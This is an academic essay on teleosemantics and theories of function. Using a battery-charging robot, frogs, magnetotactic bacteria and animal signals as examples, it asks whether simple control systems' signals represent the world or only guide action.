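# Information for action and information about the world: teleosemantics, ur-intentionality and artificial control systems

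## The question, its terms and the accounts of function

A control system uses signals to reach or keep some state. A thermostat holds a room near a set temperature, a bacterium swims towards food, and a guided torpedo turns towards a ship. Philosophers of mind and of biology disagree about whether such signals represent the world. Some hold that even a simple signal can carry information about the world, meaning that it represents something as being so and can be wrong. Others hold that simple signals only guide what the system does, and that only more complex minds have states that can be true or false. Much of the disagreement is about function, meaning what a part or process is there to do as opposed to what it merely does, and about whether functions come from evolution, from design or from the way a living thing maintains itself.

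A small wheeled robot runs on a battery. An engineer built it by hand, as a one-off, from parts in a drawer. It has an infrared receiver on each side, and its charging dock has an infrared beacon. When the battery voltage falls below a threshold, a circuit switches the motors to a docking routine. The robot then turns towards the side with the stronger reading and drives until its contacts meet those of the dock. This usually works, but electric heaters also give off infrared. When one is running across the room, the robot sometimes drives to it and pushes against it until the battery is flat.

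One natural description of the run is that the robot mistook the heater for the dock. This implies that the state of its receivers represented something false about the room. A more cautious description is that infrared from the heater produced the same turn that infrared from the dock produces, and this time the turn did not lead to a charge. Both descriptions fit everything an observer could record about the run. The dispute is over what, if anything, would make the first description true.

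### Directedness, content and covariation

Intentionality is the directedness of a state or activity at something beyond itself. Franz Brentano reintroduced the term into philosophy in 1874. The usual examples are mental states. A belief that spring is coming is about the coming of spring, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), from which these examples come, treats directedness and having content as the same feature. It is safer to use separate terms for them, because radical enactivism, one of the positions in the dispute, accepts a basic directedness but denies that it involves content.

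A state's content is what it represents as being so. The content of the belief that today is sunny determines the belief's conditions of accuracy, the ways the world must be for it to be correct. Whether the belief is true also depends on the weather. Many philosophers regard the capacity to be wrong as essential to representation, since a state that no circumstance could make incorrect would rule nothing out. For commands, the counterpart to accuracy is being carried out. An instruction to turn left is neither true nor false, but the motors may or may not carry it out.

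Covariation asks for much less. Two things covary when states of one match states of the other lawfully or reliably, as the number of rings in a trunk matches the age of the tree. People who speak of one state "carrying information" about another often mean no more than this. The standard measure is mutual information, a quantity from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. It gives the average amount by which learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the side on which the dock lies, *D*, and the reading of the robot's sensor, *R*,

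$$I(D;R) = H(D) - H(D \mid R)$$

where *H*, the entropy, measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(D) = -\sum_{d} p(d)\log_2 p(d)$$

Suppose the dock is equally likely to be on the left or on the right. Then *H(D)* is exactly 1 bit. Suppose also that the sensor, which compares the two receivers, picks the correct side 90% of the time wherever the dock is. After a reading of "left" the dock is on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right with probability 0.1, so the uncertainty that remains is

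$$-(0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

A reading of "right" leaves the same uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits. A perfect sensor would give 1 bit, and one that was correct only half the time would give none.

If the engineer swaps the two wires by mistake, the sensor picks the wrong side 90% of the time. The mutual information is still 0.53 bits, because a reading of "left" now makes it 90% likely that the dock is on the right. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables are related, regardless of which reading goes with which side. It is also symmetrical, so the position of the dock carries 0.53 bits about the sensor, though nobody would suggest that the dock represents the sensor.

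The calculation counts a reading caused by the heater among the 10% that do not match the position of the dock. Nearly all the readings, however, match the position of the strongest infrared source, and the statistics also do not establish that the dock is what they ought to match. In the sense at issue between the rival positions, a reading is information about the dock only if it has content, which means that it represents the dock as being on the left and is wrong when the dock is elsewhere. Half a bit of covariation between the readings and the dock's position does not establish whether a reading has such content.

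### Information for, and two kinds of autonomy

"Information for" also has two meanings. A signal may be information for an action, identified by its part in steering behaviour, as the stronger left reading is information for turning left. Or it may be information for a system, serving ends that belong to the system itself. In a bacterium that swims towards its food the two seem to coincide, and writers shift between them without saying so. In the robot, a signal can guide an action without serving the robot's own ends. For example, a radio command might make the robot leave its dock half charged so that another machine can use the dock. The command guides an action, as the beacon does, but the end it serves is the owner's. If the robot has no ends of its own, the beacon's signal too is information for docking without being information for the robot.

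The word "autonomous" similarly has two meanings. To an engineer, an autonomous control system regulates itself or its surroundings using its own signals, without an operator, as the docking robot does. Enactivists, who explain mind through the activity of living bodies, reserve the word for self-maintaining systems, whose own activity sustains the conditions for their existence. The robot recharges itself but never replaces a worn tyre, whereas a living cell continually rebuilds the proteins that keep it running. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (Haidemariam, 2026) conflates the two meanings. It defines the autonomy of AI agents (programs that plan and act with little supervision) as action on internal evaluations rather than external commands, but also describes such agents as self-maintaining processes. A planning loop may keep a task on course for days, but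 it does nothing to maintain the hardware or electricity supply, so evidence that an agent is autonomous in the engineer's sense is not evidence that it is autonomous in the enactivist's.

### What a theory of function has to explain

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but physiologists call the pumping its function and the sound a side effect. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, lists what philosophers traditionally expect from a theory of function. It should distinguish functions from lucky accidents. For example, a nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing is its function. The theory should also make sense of how citing a function sometimes explains why a trait exists, and it should allow a thing to have a function that it cannot perform.

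That last demand matters most to the argument over content. A damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete melatonin and still have the function of secreting it, which is why its failure counts as a malfunction. A kneecap doesn't secrete melatonin either, but it isn't malfunctioning, because it lacks that function. Likewise, a receiver with a snapped wire malfunctions if receivers have the function of detecting infrared, while the paint on the chassis detects nothing and does not malfunction. The robot's run to the heater fits neither description, because no part has broken and the receivers respond to infrared exactly as they do near the dock. Anyone who wants to call the run an error therefore needs to define the function in terms of the dock and not merely infrared, or else appeal to something besides function.

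Philosophers call functions "normative" because something that has a function can malfunction. Garson and the defenders of teleological theories whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys use the word descriptively, to distinguish working properly from failing to. They do not mean that anybody ought, in a moral or practical sense, to secrete melatonin. They do need to explain which facts the distinction rests on.

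### Goals and feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that could forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) to that work. The short essay became central to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. It classifies behaviour by input and output alone, leaving aside the object's inner structure. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful when one may interpret it as heading for a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" when negative feedback controls it, so that signals from the goal show how far off the object still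 is and hold back movements that would overshoot.

Their definition excludes a clock, which runs in good order but towards no final condition. It also excludes a gun, which may serve its user's purpose but can also be fired at random, so the goal is not intrinsic to the gun. A target-seeking torpedo meets the definition because the goal is intrinsic to how it works. The docking robot closely resembles another of their cases, a machine that steers towards a moving light. If such a machine overshoots badly, the correction throws it too far the other way, and the swings grow until it misses. They compared this with patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. They held that the same analysis of behaviour applies to machines and organisms.

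The essay deals with the behaviour of whole objects. Later writers, including Ernest Nagel and Christopher Boorse, applied the idea to parts. Modern discussions of function usually begin with Nagel's treatment in *The Structure of Science* (1961), according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*. On the goal-contribution account, the function of a part is its contribution to a goal of the system. A system has a goal if it is end-directed, meaning that it tends to reach or keep a state despite disturbances. Boorse took the goals of organisms to be survival and reproduction, and their parts' functions to be the statistically typical contributions to those goals. The account fits temperature regulation well, because sweating and shivering have opposite effects but both help to keep body temperature steady. It also correctly identifies pumping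 as the heart's function, since pumping typically helps an animal to survive and the thumping sound does not.

Following Mark Bedau, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) object in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* that the cybernetic criterion cannot distinguish goal-directed systems from physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium. A marble in a bowl, for example, rolls back to the bottom after every push, but nobody credits it with a goal. The 1943 scheme partly answers this objection by classing the marble as passive, because all the energy for its return comes from the push. Mossio and colleagues also object that the account cannot separate functions from accidental contributions to a goal. Boorse responded by accepting a vague boundary that depends on how often or how consistently an item contributes.

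The heater case raises a different problem. Rosenblueth and colleagues define feedback by signals that come from the goal. When the robot homes in on the heater, infrared from the heater corrects every swerve, and the run ends with the robot in a definite spatial relation to the heater. Taken literally, the definition makes the heater the goal of that run, and the robot reached it. To call the dock the goal, we have to look beyond the single run to what the robot usually reaches, what it needs, or what its builder intended.

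### Causal roles

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defined function without appealing to goals. An investigator chooses a capacity of a system and explains it by the simpler capacities of the system's parts and the way the parts are arranged. A part's function is what it contributes to the chosen capacity. For example, the circulatory system can transport material round the body partly because the heart can pump, so pumping is the heart's function relative to that analysis. The account suits a physiologist studying an unfamiliar organ or a mechanic studying an unfamiliar engine, since neither needs to know how the thing came to exist or whether it benefits anyone.

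The weakness of this account is that it assigns functions too freely. A patient's chest and a doctor with a stethoscope form a system with the capacity to reveal a faulty valve, and the sound of the heart contributes to that capacity, so relative to this analysis the sound has a function. In *Normativity without Artifice*, Bauer (2007) gives an example without an organism. The Moon's gravity helps explain the tides and its magnetic field does not, but saying that the gravity serves the purpose of making tides would be plain metaphor. Defenders have replied by limiting the account to systems with a hierarchy of levels or, as Carl Craver does, by allowing background assumptions from outside the theory to decide which capacity to analyse. Craver's reply reflects scientific practice, but he gives up on finding a fact in the organism that makes pumping the heart's function and thumping a side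 effect.

Malfunction is the other problem for causal-role theories. A heart that cannot pump contributes nothing to circulation, so on a simple reading it has lost its function rather than failed to perform it. Some causal-role theorists reply that biology can manage without a notion of malfunction, and others that abnormal functioning is a departure from what is statistically typical. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues that the usual case for excluding dysfunction from causal-role theories is deeply flawed, and that claims about dysfunction help explain things within a functional analysis. If that is right, malfunction alone does not decide between Cummins's account and historical accounts of function.

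### Selected effects

Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that X has the function Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Unlike the causal-role account, this lets a function explain why its bearer exists. But the definition is too broad. Boorse imagined a leak in a hose whose gas knocks out the one person who would have mended it. The leak persists because it releases gas, so Wright's definition wrongly makes releasing gas its function.

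Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander made the "because" more precise by defining it in terms of selection. In Neander's version for physiology, an item's function is whatever earlier items of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genotype behind the item. Ancestral hearts both pumped blood and made a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals leave more offspring, so pumping is the heart's function. In Garson's example, if biologists are right that zebra stripes spread because they keep off biting flies, then keeping off flies is their function, and entertaining guests on safari is not. The account allows for malfunction, since a heart that cannot pump today still has the function of pumping because of what ancestral hearts did.

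On a historical account, an item's function can depend on how far back the history goes. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of the emu's ancestors for flight, but nobody thinks that an emu's wings now malfunction. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection. New items raise the opposite problem, because they have no ancestors of their own type. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) lets such an item derive a function from the device that produced it. When that device works under abnormal conditions and produces something with the wrong structure, the product has a derived function that it cannot perform.

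Selection processes other than natural selection can also give traits functions. Millikan and David Papineau, among others, had already included learning by trial and error. If an animal tries several behaviours and pulling a lever brings food, it comes to pull the lever more often and do the other things less. Producing food is then the function of pulling the lever, even though none of the animal's ancestors encountered a lever. Garson extends the principle to things that do not reproduce. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because the neurons of a kitten blind in both eyes remain normally responsive to either eye. The connections from the open eye must be displacing the others. The connections do not reproduce, but some persist while others are lost. Garson therefore defines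 the function of a trait as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction, or its differential retention, within a population.

Those last three words are meant to meet the obvious objection that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson replies that how long one rock lasts makes no difference to the others, so the rocks form an aggregate and not a population. Neander then raised the case of a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson answered that members of a proper population also affect a large number of the others, not only their immediate neighbours. This condition looks a little tailored to the example, and it needs careful handling when applied to synapses, which compete with others on the same target cell. Garson (2024) returns to the point in *Functions and Populations* because several critics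 had attacked the appeal to populations.

#### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a perfect physical replica of himself created by an accidental collision of particles. Swampman has no ancestors and no past, so on the selected-effects account his heart pumps but does not have the function of pumping. If content depends on such functions, as teleosemantics maintains, his brain states have no content either, and he would have no beliefs even though he would greet Davidson's friends and seem to converse with them.

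Defenders of historical accounts have answered in different ways. Neander argues that the intuition is mistaken. In nature, she says, anything organised as intricately as an eye has come from a process of design, natural or otherwise, and we apply a habit of thought formed on real eyes to a case where there was no such process. She and Millikan also compare their theories with the discovery that water is H₂O. People in 1700 could suppose that there might be water without H₂O, but they were wrong about what was possible. Papineau does not dispute the intuition but denies that it matters, because his theory is about what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Others, such as Bence Nanay, drop history and define a trait's function by what would contribute to the organism's fitness.

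The Swampman objection is stronger against historical accounts of content than against historical accounts of function. A historical theorist can easily concede that Swampman's heart merely behaves like a thing with a function, but it is harder to accept that nothing seems any way to him, and if he has sensations, it is difficult to see how he could have no intentional states. The theorist must then hold either that consciousness also depends on history or that it can exist without intentionality, and some defenders have taken each position.

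Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard object that if a function consists wholly in past selection, a biologist can learn nothing from it about the organism being studied. This objection doesn't depend on imaginary cases.

### Self-maintaining organisation

Mossio and colleagues try to keep Wright's loop and to find it inside the present organism instead of among its ancestors. In their definition, a trait has a function in a system if and only if it meets three conditions:

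- the trait contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system;
- the organisation, through constraints that it exerts, produces and maintains the trait;
- the system has a differentiated organisation, meaning that it makes distinct structures which contribute in different ways to its upkeep.

*Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) defines a function, in short, as a contribution to the organisation that in turn maintains the trait. The heart meets this definition. Its pumping helps keep the body alive by carrying nutrients to the cells and waste away from them, and the body in turn maintains the heart. The same body also makes many other organs, which contribute in different ways.

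Each condition excludes some cases. Oxygen helps to maintain an animal, but the animal does not make it, so oxygen is useful but has no function. A candle flame maintains itself in a modest way by keeping the temperature above the combustion threshold, vaporising wax and drawing in air. But its ingredients all converge on a single pattern, and we cannot assign different contributions to different parts, so the flame has no functional parts.

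Mossio and colleagues treat pumping as the heart's primary function, the one that belongs to the most basic way in which the organism keeps itself going. They allow that the heart's sound could have a secondary function in a society with doctors, where it may help a patient get a diagnosis and so help keep the heart itself alive. They say the same of a nose that supports glasses, which is Garson's example of a lucky accident. Their account therefore distinguishes functions from side effects, but what counts as a function can change with the surrounding way of life.

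Swampman is less of a problem for this account. His heart helps maintain the body that maintains it, so it would have its function almost from the first beat, although a strict reader could object that the body did not produce the heart. Reproduction is the standard counterexample. Ovaries and testes do nothing to maintain the animal that makes them, and the offspring they help produce did not make them either. Mossio and colleagues concede that such organs have no function with respect to the individual. They propose that the loop of maintenance lies in a larger system of successive generations, and admit that the theory of such systems had yet to be developed. Saborido and colleagues took up these cross-generation functions two years later.

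The account also has to separate malfunction from irrelevance. A failing valve and a harmless mole are both products of the body that contribute nothing to its upkeep. The valve is dysfunctional because this organism belongs to a class of systems whose way of maintaining itself includes a working valve. The function of a part therefore depends partly on facts about a class, not only on the present organisation of one individual, but those facts need not involve ancestors. Where a trait no longer does what selection once favoured it for, Mossio and colleagues conclude that it once had a function but no longer has one. They present this as a difference from selected-effects theories, but a theory that counts only recent selection will often lead to the same conclusion.

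### Designers' intentions

Most people give a simpler account of the functions of artefacts. A trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because a designer or user intends it to. This account can explain how an artefact has a function it fails to perform. Bauer mentions Samuel Langley's launching apparatus, which was meant to give his early flying machine its initial lift. It did not, and under the laws of physics it could not have, but that was still its function.

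However, people also use artefacts in ways their makers did not intend. Old tyres, for example, make good boat fenders. Haidemariam reports that critics of the intentional view have widely raised this objection, pointing to the functions that artefacts acquire through use, reinterpretation and the institutions around them.

Explaining function by a designer's intentions has a more serious limit for a theory of content. An intention is itself a state with content, so explaining content by function and function by intention is circular unless some functions have another source. An engineer's intentions may help explain the content of a robot's signals, but the engineer has no designer whose intentions could explain the content of the engineer's own mind.

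Paul Sheldon Davies accepts that intentions fix the functions of artefacts but holds that nothing fixes the functions of natural systems. He suggests that the appearance of purpose in nature is a fact about human psychology. William James made a similar point in 1890 when he wrote that survival becomes a standard only when an onlooker treats it as one. If Davies is right, the robot's receivers have a literal function and a bacterium's receptors have none, which reverses the usual ranking. Bauer thinks that functions in nature are real, but concedes that pointing to selection does not refute Davies, since it is not obvious that a lineage which has avoided extinction has met any standard. Millikan declines the challenge, offering a theoretical definition of function that is useful in science rather than an account of the everyday concept of purpose.

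### The robot's receivers

The accounts differ sharply on the docking robot, and they differ further on a physically identical duplicate formed by accident in a scrapyard.

| Account | Function of the receivers in the hand-built robot | In the scrapyard duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal contribution | Steering towards the state that the robot tends to reach | The same |
| Causal role | Steering, relative to an analysis of how the robot docks | The same |
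| Selected effects | None of their own; perhaps one derived from the engineer | None |
| Organisational | None | None |
| Designers' intentions | Finding the dock | None, until somebody puts it to use |

The entry for selected effects reflects the fact that the engineer built only one robot, so there were no earlier robots of its kind for any process to favour. Whether repeated rounds of building or training would count as selection is a separate question. Garson explicitly excludes artefacts from his theory. On Millikan's account of derived functions, the robot might inherit a function from the engineer's capacity to form and carry out plans. That capacity is itself a product of selection, so the robot's functions would ultimately depend on its maker's biology.

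On the organisational account, the robot's receivers clearly lack functions, but the battery charge is a less clear case. The robot neither makes nor repairs its receivers, so they fail the condition that a system should produce and maintain its own functional parts. The charge, however, powers the run to the dock, and the run restores the charge, which makes at least a small loop of the kind the account requires. Mossio and colleagues leave artefacts for later work and do not discuss such a case. In their examples, a flame that stops burning no longer exists and a cell that stops renewing its proteins soon falls apart, whereas a robot with a flat battery stays intact and runs again when somebody charges it.

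The goal-contribution account can treat the run with the heater as a failure if it identifies the goal from many runs together, or takes the goal to be a charged battery. The causal-role account can do so if the investigator has chosen docking as the capacity to explain. Intentions can refer to the dock directly, but the result then depends on whose intention is used. The engineer meant the robot to use its receivers to find the dock, which it failed to do beside the heater. The manufacturer of the receivers meant them to detect infrared, and they still did so there.

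## Teleosemantics: functions give states content about the world

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which the content of a state depends on functions, usually selected-effect functions. If one of these theories is right, even a very simple control system can have information about the world, because a signal with a suitable function is wrong whenever the world doesn't match it. The best-known versions are those of Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Fred Dretske, who started from information theory. All three think that function makes error possible, but they disagree about which function fixes a signal's content, and therefore about what a signal in a frog's brain represents.

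### From causes to functions

One simpler theory does without functions, but it leaves no room for error. It says that a state represents cats if and only if cats are always its cause. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and comes to believe that a cat is there. Since a fox has now caused the state, its content on this theory must be "a cat or a small fox", and Joan's belief is true. Any cause we might call mistaken becomes part of the content in this way. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Similarly, the docking robot's signal would represent "the dock or an electric heater", and its run to the heater would not be an error.

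Functions help because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The biologist John Maynard Smith, quoted in *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology* (Dickins, 2023), compared a cloud with a weather forecast. A cloud's shape provides information about whether it will rain, but nobody thinks that is why the cloud has that shape. A forecast does have its form because it conveys information. Defenders of teleosemantics think that many natural signals resemble the forecast because selection has preserved them for how they match the world.

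*Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) sets out the argument as a schema. A mechanism, called the consumer, has the biological purpose of achieving an end E, and it responds to a signal R with some behaviour B. If C is the condition that ensures that B achieves E, then R represents C, and R is true if C obtains and false otherwise. The main attraction of the approach is that it defines truth without using any notion of meaning.

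Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Looking up protects a monkey only if there is an eagle, so the content of the call is that an eagle is near. Papineau asks us to suppose that passing clouds and aeroplanes set off the eagle call far more often than eagles do. Selection could easily produce monkeys that give so many false alarms, since a needless glance upwards does little harm and an undetected eagle may kill. The call would still represent eagles, because the false alarms do nothing to sustain the habit of calling and looking up.

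The best reason to credit simple signals with more than covariation is that correlations can fail to explain the responses to them. In Papineau's imagined troop, the calls correlate more closely with clouds than with eagles, and a list of correlations would not reveal why the monkeys look up. They look up because eagles are sometimes there, even if rarely.

Papineau also answers the worry that a signal means something only to an interpreter whose own thoughts already have meaning. On his account, a consumer interprets a signal by acting in a way that suits some condition, and need not think anything to do so. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that such theories already assume a system organised to represent.

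### The function of indicating

Dretske built his theory from a strict notion of indication. A state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and, given certain background conditions,

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

A state cannot indicate something that is not the case, so indication leaves no room for error. Dretske therefore proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" no longer indicates that the tank is full, but it still has the function of indicating the fuel level, so it misrepresents an empty tank as full. The docking robot's sensor picks the correct side 90% of the time, but it strictly indicates the dock's position only if the background conditions exclude electric heaters.

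Dretske looked for a natural case of error in ocean bacteria that need oxygen-free surroundings. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. An experimenter can lead them upwards to their death by holding a bar magnet nearby. One might say that the bacteria have then received false information about where the safe sediment lies.

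Whether the magnetosomes' signal is false depends on how we describe their function. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, the signal is false. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the signal is accurate, because the field near the bar magnet points that way. The selection history fits both descriptions, because magnetosomes could indicate the sediment only by indicating the field.

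Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, the question of why a signal should represent something far along the causal chain instead of a nearer link. Giving the bacterium a second sense, such as the ability to detect light, does not solve the problem, because the bacterium might then merely represent "magnetic north or dim light".

Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep acquiring new ways to detect the same distant thing, no fixed list of nearby stimuli covers everything that might trigger its signal, so the distant thing is the only remaining candidate for what the signal represents. Whether this works is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another problem is that the requirement would deny determinate content to bacteria and to animals whose senses work without learning. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning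 as a general requirement, though he still thought it necessary for content that explains behaviour. His example is therefore weak evidence, even on his own theory, that the simplest control systems represent anything.

### The conditions for success

Millikan pays more attention to what happens after a signal occurs. On her theory a representation always stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which acts on it, and selection or learning has adapted each to the other. To find the content of a signal, one asks three things in order:

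1. What did earlier consumers of this kind do that caused such consumers to survive or spread?
2. How did they usually manage to do it? Millikan calls this the "Normal" way, which means the historically important way and not the most frequent one.
3. What match between the signals and the world helps to explain those successes?

A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger at the time and place of the splash, so a splash represents danger then and there. A splash at another time or place represents danger at that time or place, so a rule maps each signal in the system to a state of affairs. Splashes only had to coincide with danger often enough to make diving worthwhile; they didn't have to guarantee it.

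A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system is the producer of the signal, and the consumer is the machinery that catches prey, whose function is to supply food. Catching such a thing fed the frog's ancestors when the thing was food, so on Millikan's theory the signal means "frog food there, now". She treats the bacteria similarly. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, she takes the magnetosomes to direct the bacterium away from oxygen, not towards north, so the bar magnet causes a plain error.

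One difficulty is that success depends on many conditions. The frog needed oxygen and gravity as well as a fly, but its signal surely does not represent gravity. Several of Millikan's interpreters answer that a signal can represent only conditions specific to it, which excludes gravity because gravity is the same whether or not the frog sees a fly.

That answer does not cover every case. An infected fly may kill the frog, and so may a nearby crow, so the condition for success seems to be "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the content could be this specific only if the visual system had the function of producing states that match such conditions, which would require it to be sensitive to evidence of them. She thinks no such evidence reaches the frog's eye. But if most flies in the pond are healthy, a small dark moving shape is some evidence of healthy food, just as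 it is of food. Her reply also makes the content depend on what the producer can detect, which is where Neander's theory starts.

### What the senses respond to

Neander begins with what she calls response functions. A sensory system has the function of responding to C by going into state R if selection favoured earlier systems of its type because C caused them to go into R. State R then has the content that C is present.

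The frog's visual system responds to a configuration of visible features, roughly being small, dark and moving. It is not sensitive to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for that sensitivity. The content is therefore "something small, dark and moving there", and a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt makes no perceptual mistake, even though it gets no meal. Errors occur when the system responds to the wrong kind of thing, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

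Light reflected from the fly also causes the signal, so Neander needs an answer to Dretske's problem of distal content. She points to an asymmetry between means and end. Selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, but not the reverse, so the frog represents the object.

The implications for the bacteria are less clear. The sediment does not cause the magnetosomes to turn, so it cannot be the content. If the content is the direction of the local magnetic field, the bar magnet causes no error. But one could argue that selection favoured turning with the local field as a means of turning with the Earth's field. The bacterium would then misrepresent something, though not the location of oxygen. Neander offers the theory for sensory and perceptual systems, and a bacterium may have neither.

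| Theory | Content of the frog's signal | Snapping at a speck of dirt | Content of the magnetosomes' signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, with learning required | Not determinate unless the frog can learn new ways to detect its prey | No clear error | Not determinate |
| Millikan | Food | Error | The direction away from oxygen |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No error | A magnetic field, if it has content |

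Neander defends her account of the frog by appealing to science. Researchers explain how frogs see by referring to the visible features that the nervous system picks out, and mainstream theories of vision hold that animals represent surface features before deeper properties such as being edible. Papineau thinks that she reaches her verdict by wrongly assuming that a trait in a healthy animal cannot malfunction merely because the environment is unhelpful. If we drop that assumption, a healthy frog can misrepresent a passing speck of mud as prey.

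Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is meant as a counterexample to theories like Millikan's. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures in whom a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects the kimu from snorf. On Millikan's theory the state therefore means "no snorf here", even though a kimu would walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf. Neander's theory gives the more natural content, "red".

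Papineau answers that our intuition adds general colour vision to the story. If the kimu had it, they could also use it to find apples or avoid blood. Success in all those activities would depend on redness, so his theory would give the content "red" too. If the state only moves them out of danger, he sees nothing odd in taking it to represent safety. On this view, whether a signal represents what a creature detects or what benefits the creature depends partly on how many uses the creature has for it.

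### Fly, food or small dark thing

Fodor used the frog to object to teleosemantics as a whole. Suppose that in the frog's habitat, something is a fly if and only if it is a small, dark, moving thing. Then snapping at flies was adaptive exactly when snapping at small, dark, moving things was. We can therefore describe the function of the frog's detector as detecting flies or as detecting small, dark, moving things. If the detector's content depends on which description we choose, that content is not a natural fact about the frog.

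Some philosophers tried to answer with Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. Sober described a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls happen to be green, there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because colour doesn't affect which balls fall through. Similarly, one might say there was selection for catching food but only selection of catching dark things, because a frog that caught inedible dark specks would have gained nothing.

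Goode and Griffiths argued in 1995 that this misuses Sober's distinction by treating complementary descriptions of a function as mutually exclusive. Being small and dark plays a causal role in feeding the frog, whereas greenness plays none in the toy. The detector responds to small dark things, which helps the frog catch flies and so feeds it, and selection favoured the detector for doing all three.

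Neander gives an example with the same structure. A change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes increases their uptake of oxygen, which lets them move to higher ground, where richer pasture improves their health. Every step contributed to the selection of the altered haemoglobin. This form of the objection is stronger than Fodor's because it does not depend on the unrealistic assumption that flies and small dark things always coincide.

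Papineau's reply uses what he calls specific functions. The heart has the function of pumping blood, and by pumping blood it serves the further functions of circulating oxygen and keeping the animal alive. It shares these further functions with the lungs and other organs, and if the lungs fail, the heart has still done its job. Its specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce at the level of analysis where it first appears as a single component.

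On this account, the specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flying insects, because a faulty stomach is not a fault in that system. The signal belongs to that system, so it represents a flying insect in a certain direction. Papineau had earlier accepted that the frog's signal was indeterminate, and he credits Neander's work on specific functions for changing his mind.

The reply separates catching from swallowing and digesting, but it is less successful at separating "insect" from "food", since both describe what the frog catches at the same step.

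Nicholas Agar combines the candidates into "small, dark, moving food". Manolo Martínez suggests that the content is the natural kind that explains why these properties so often occur together, which would make it something like "fly". Daniel Dennett sees no problem in leaving the content indeterminate, and Karl Bergman compares the indeterminacy to vagueness. He adds that there are good reasons to think the indeterminacy does not extend to human beliefs, and that it would explain why philosophers have never settled what the frog's signal means.

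The comparison with vagueness is reasonable for the frog. All the proposed contents are true of an ordinary fly, and all are false when a brain-damaged frog snaps at its own leg. They differ only in cases such as the speck of dirt, so the frog's signal can be right or wrong even if its exact content is unsettled. The comparison is weaker for the bacteria, because the bar magnet is the only apparent error and whether it counts as one depends entirely on which content we choose. The indeterminacy objection is therefore strongest against the claim that the simplest control systems represent the world.

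### Signals that describe and direct

A shopping list and an inventory may contain the same words, but when the words don't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag's contents if the list is a shopping list and in the list itself if it is an inventory. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) uses this example from Elizabeth Anscombe to define two kinds of representation. A directive representation has the function of guiding its users to bring about what it represents. A descriptive representation has a truth condition, which must hold for the way it guides its users to fulfil their functions as it did in the past.

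Millikan argues that many animal signals are both directive and descriptive. When a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks come and eat. The call has the function of bringing them to the food, so it has a directive content, roughly "come here now and eat". It can perform that function only if food is there, so it also has a descriptive content, "here's food now". Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

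They differ from a description joined to an instruction because they can guide action without inference. A creature can use a pure description, such as a belief that there is food by the barn, only if it also has a goal and can draw a practical conclusion from the two. A pure instruction also has to be combined with facts. The chick needs no such inference, because the call leads straight to movement, and where the chick goes varies with where the hen calls. Millikan thinks that separate beliefs and desires probably evolved later from signals of this more primitive kind.

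The honeybee's dance is a more elaborate example. A forager that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a waggling run, whose direction and length vary with the direction and distance of the flowers. Other bees then fly in the corresponding direction for the corresponding distance. The dance is descriptive because their flight succeeds only if there is nectar at that location, and directive because it has the function of sending bees there.

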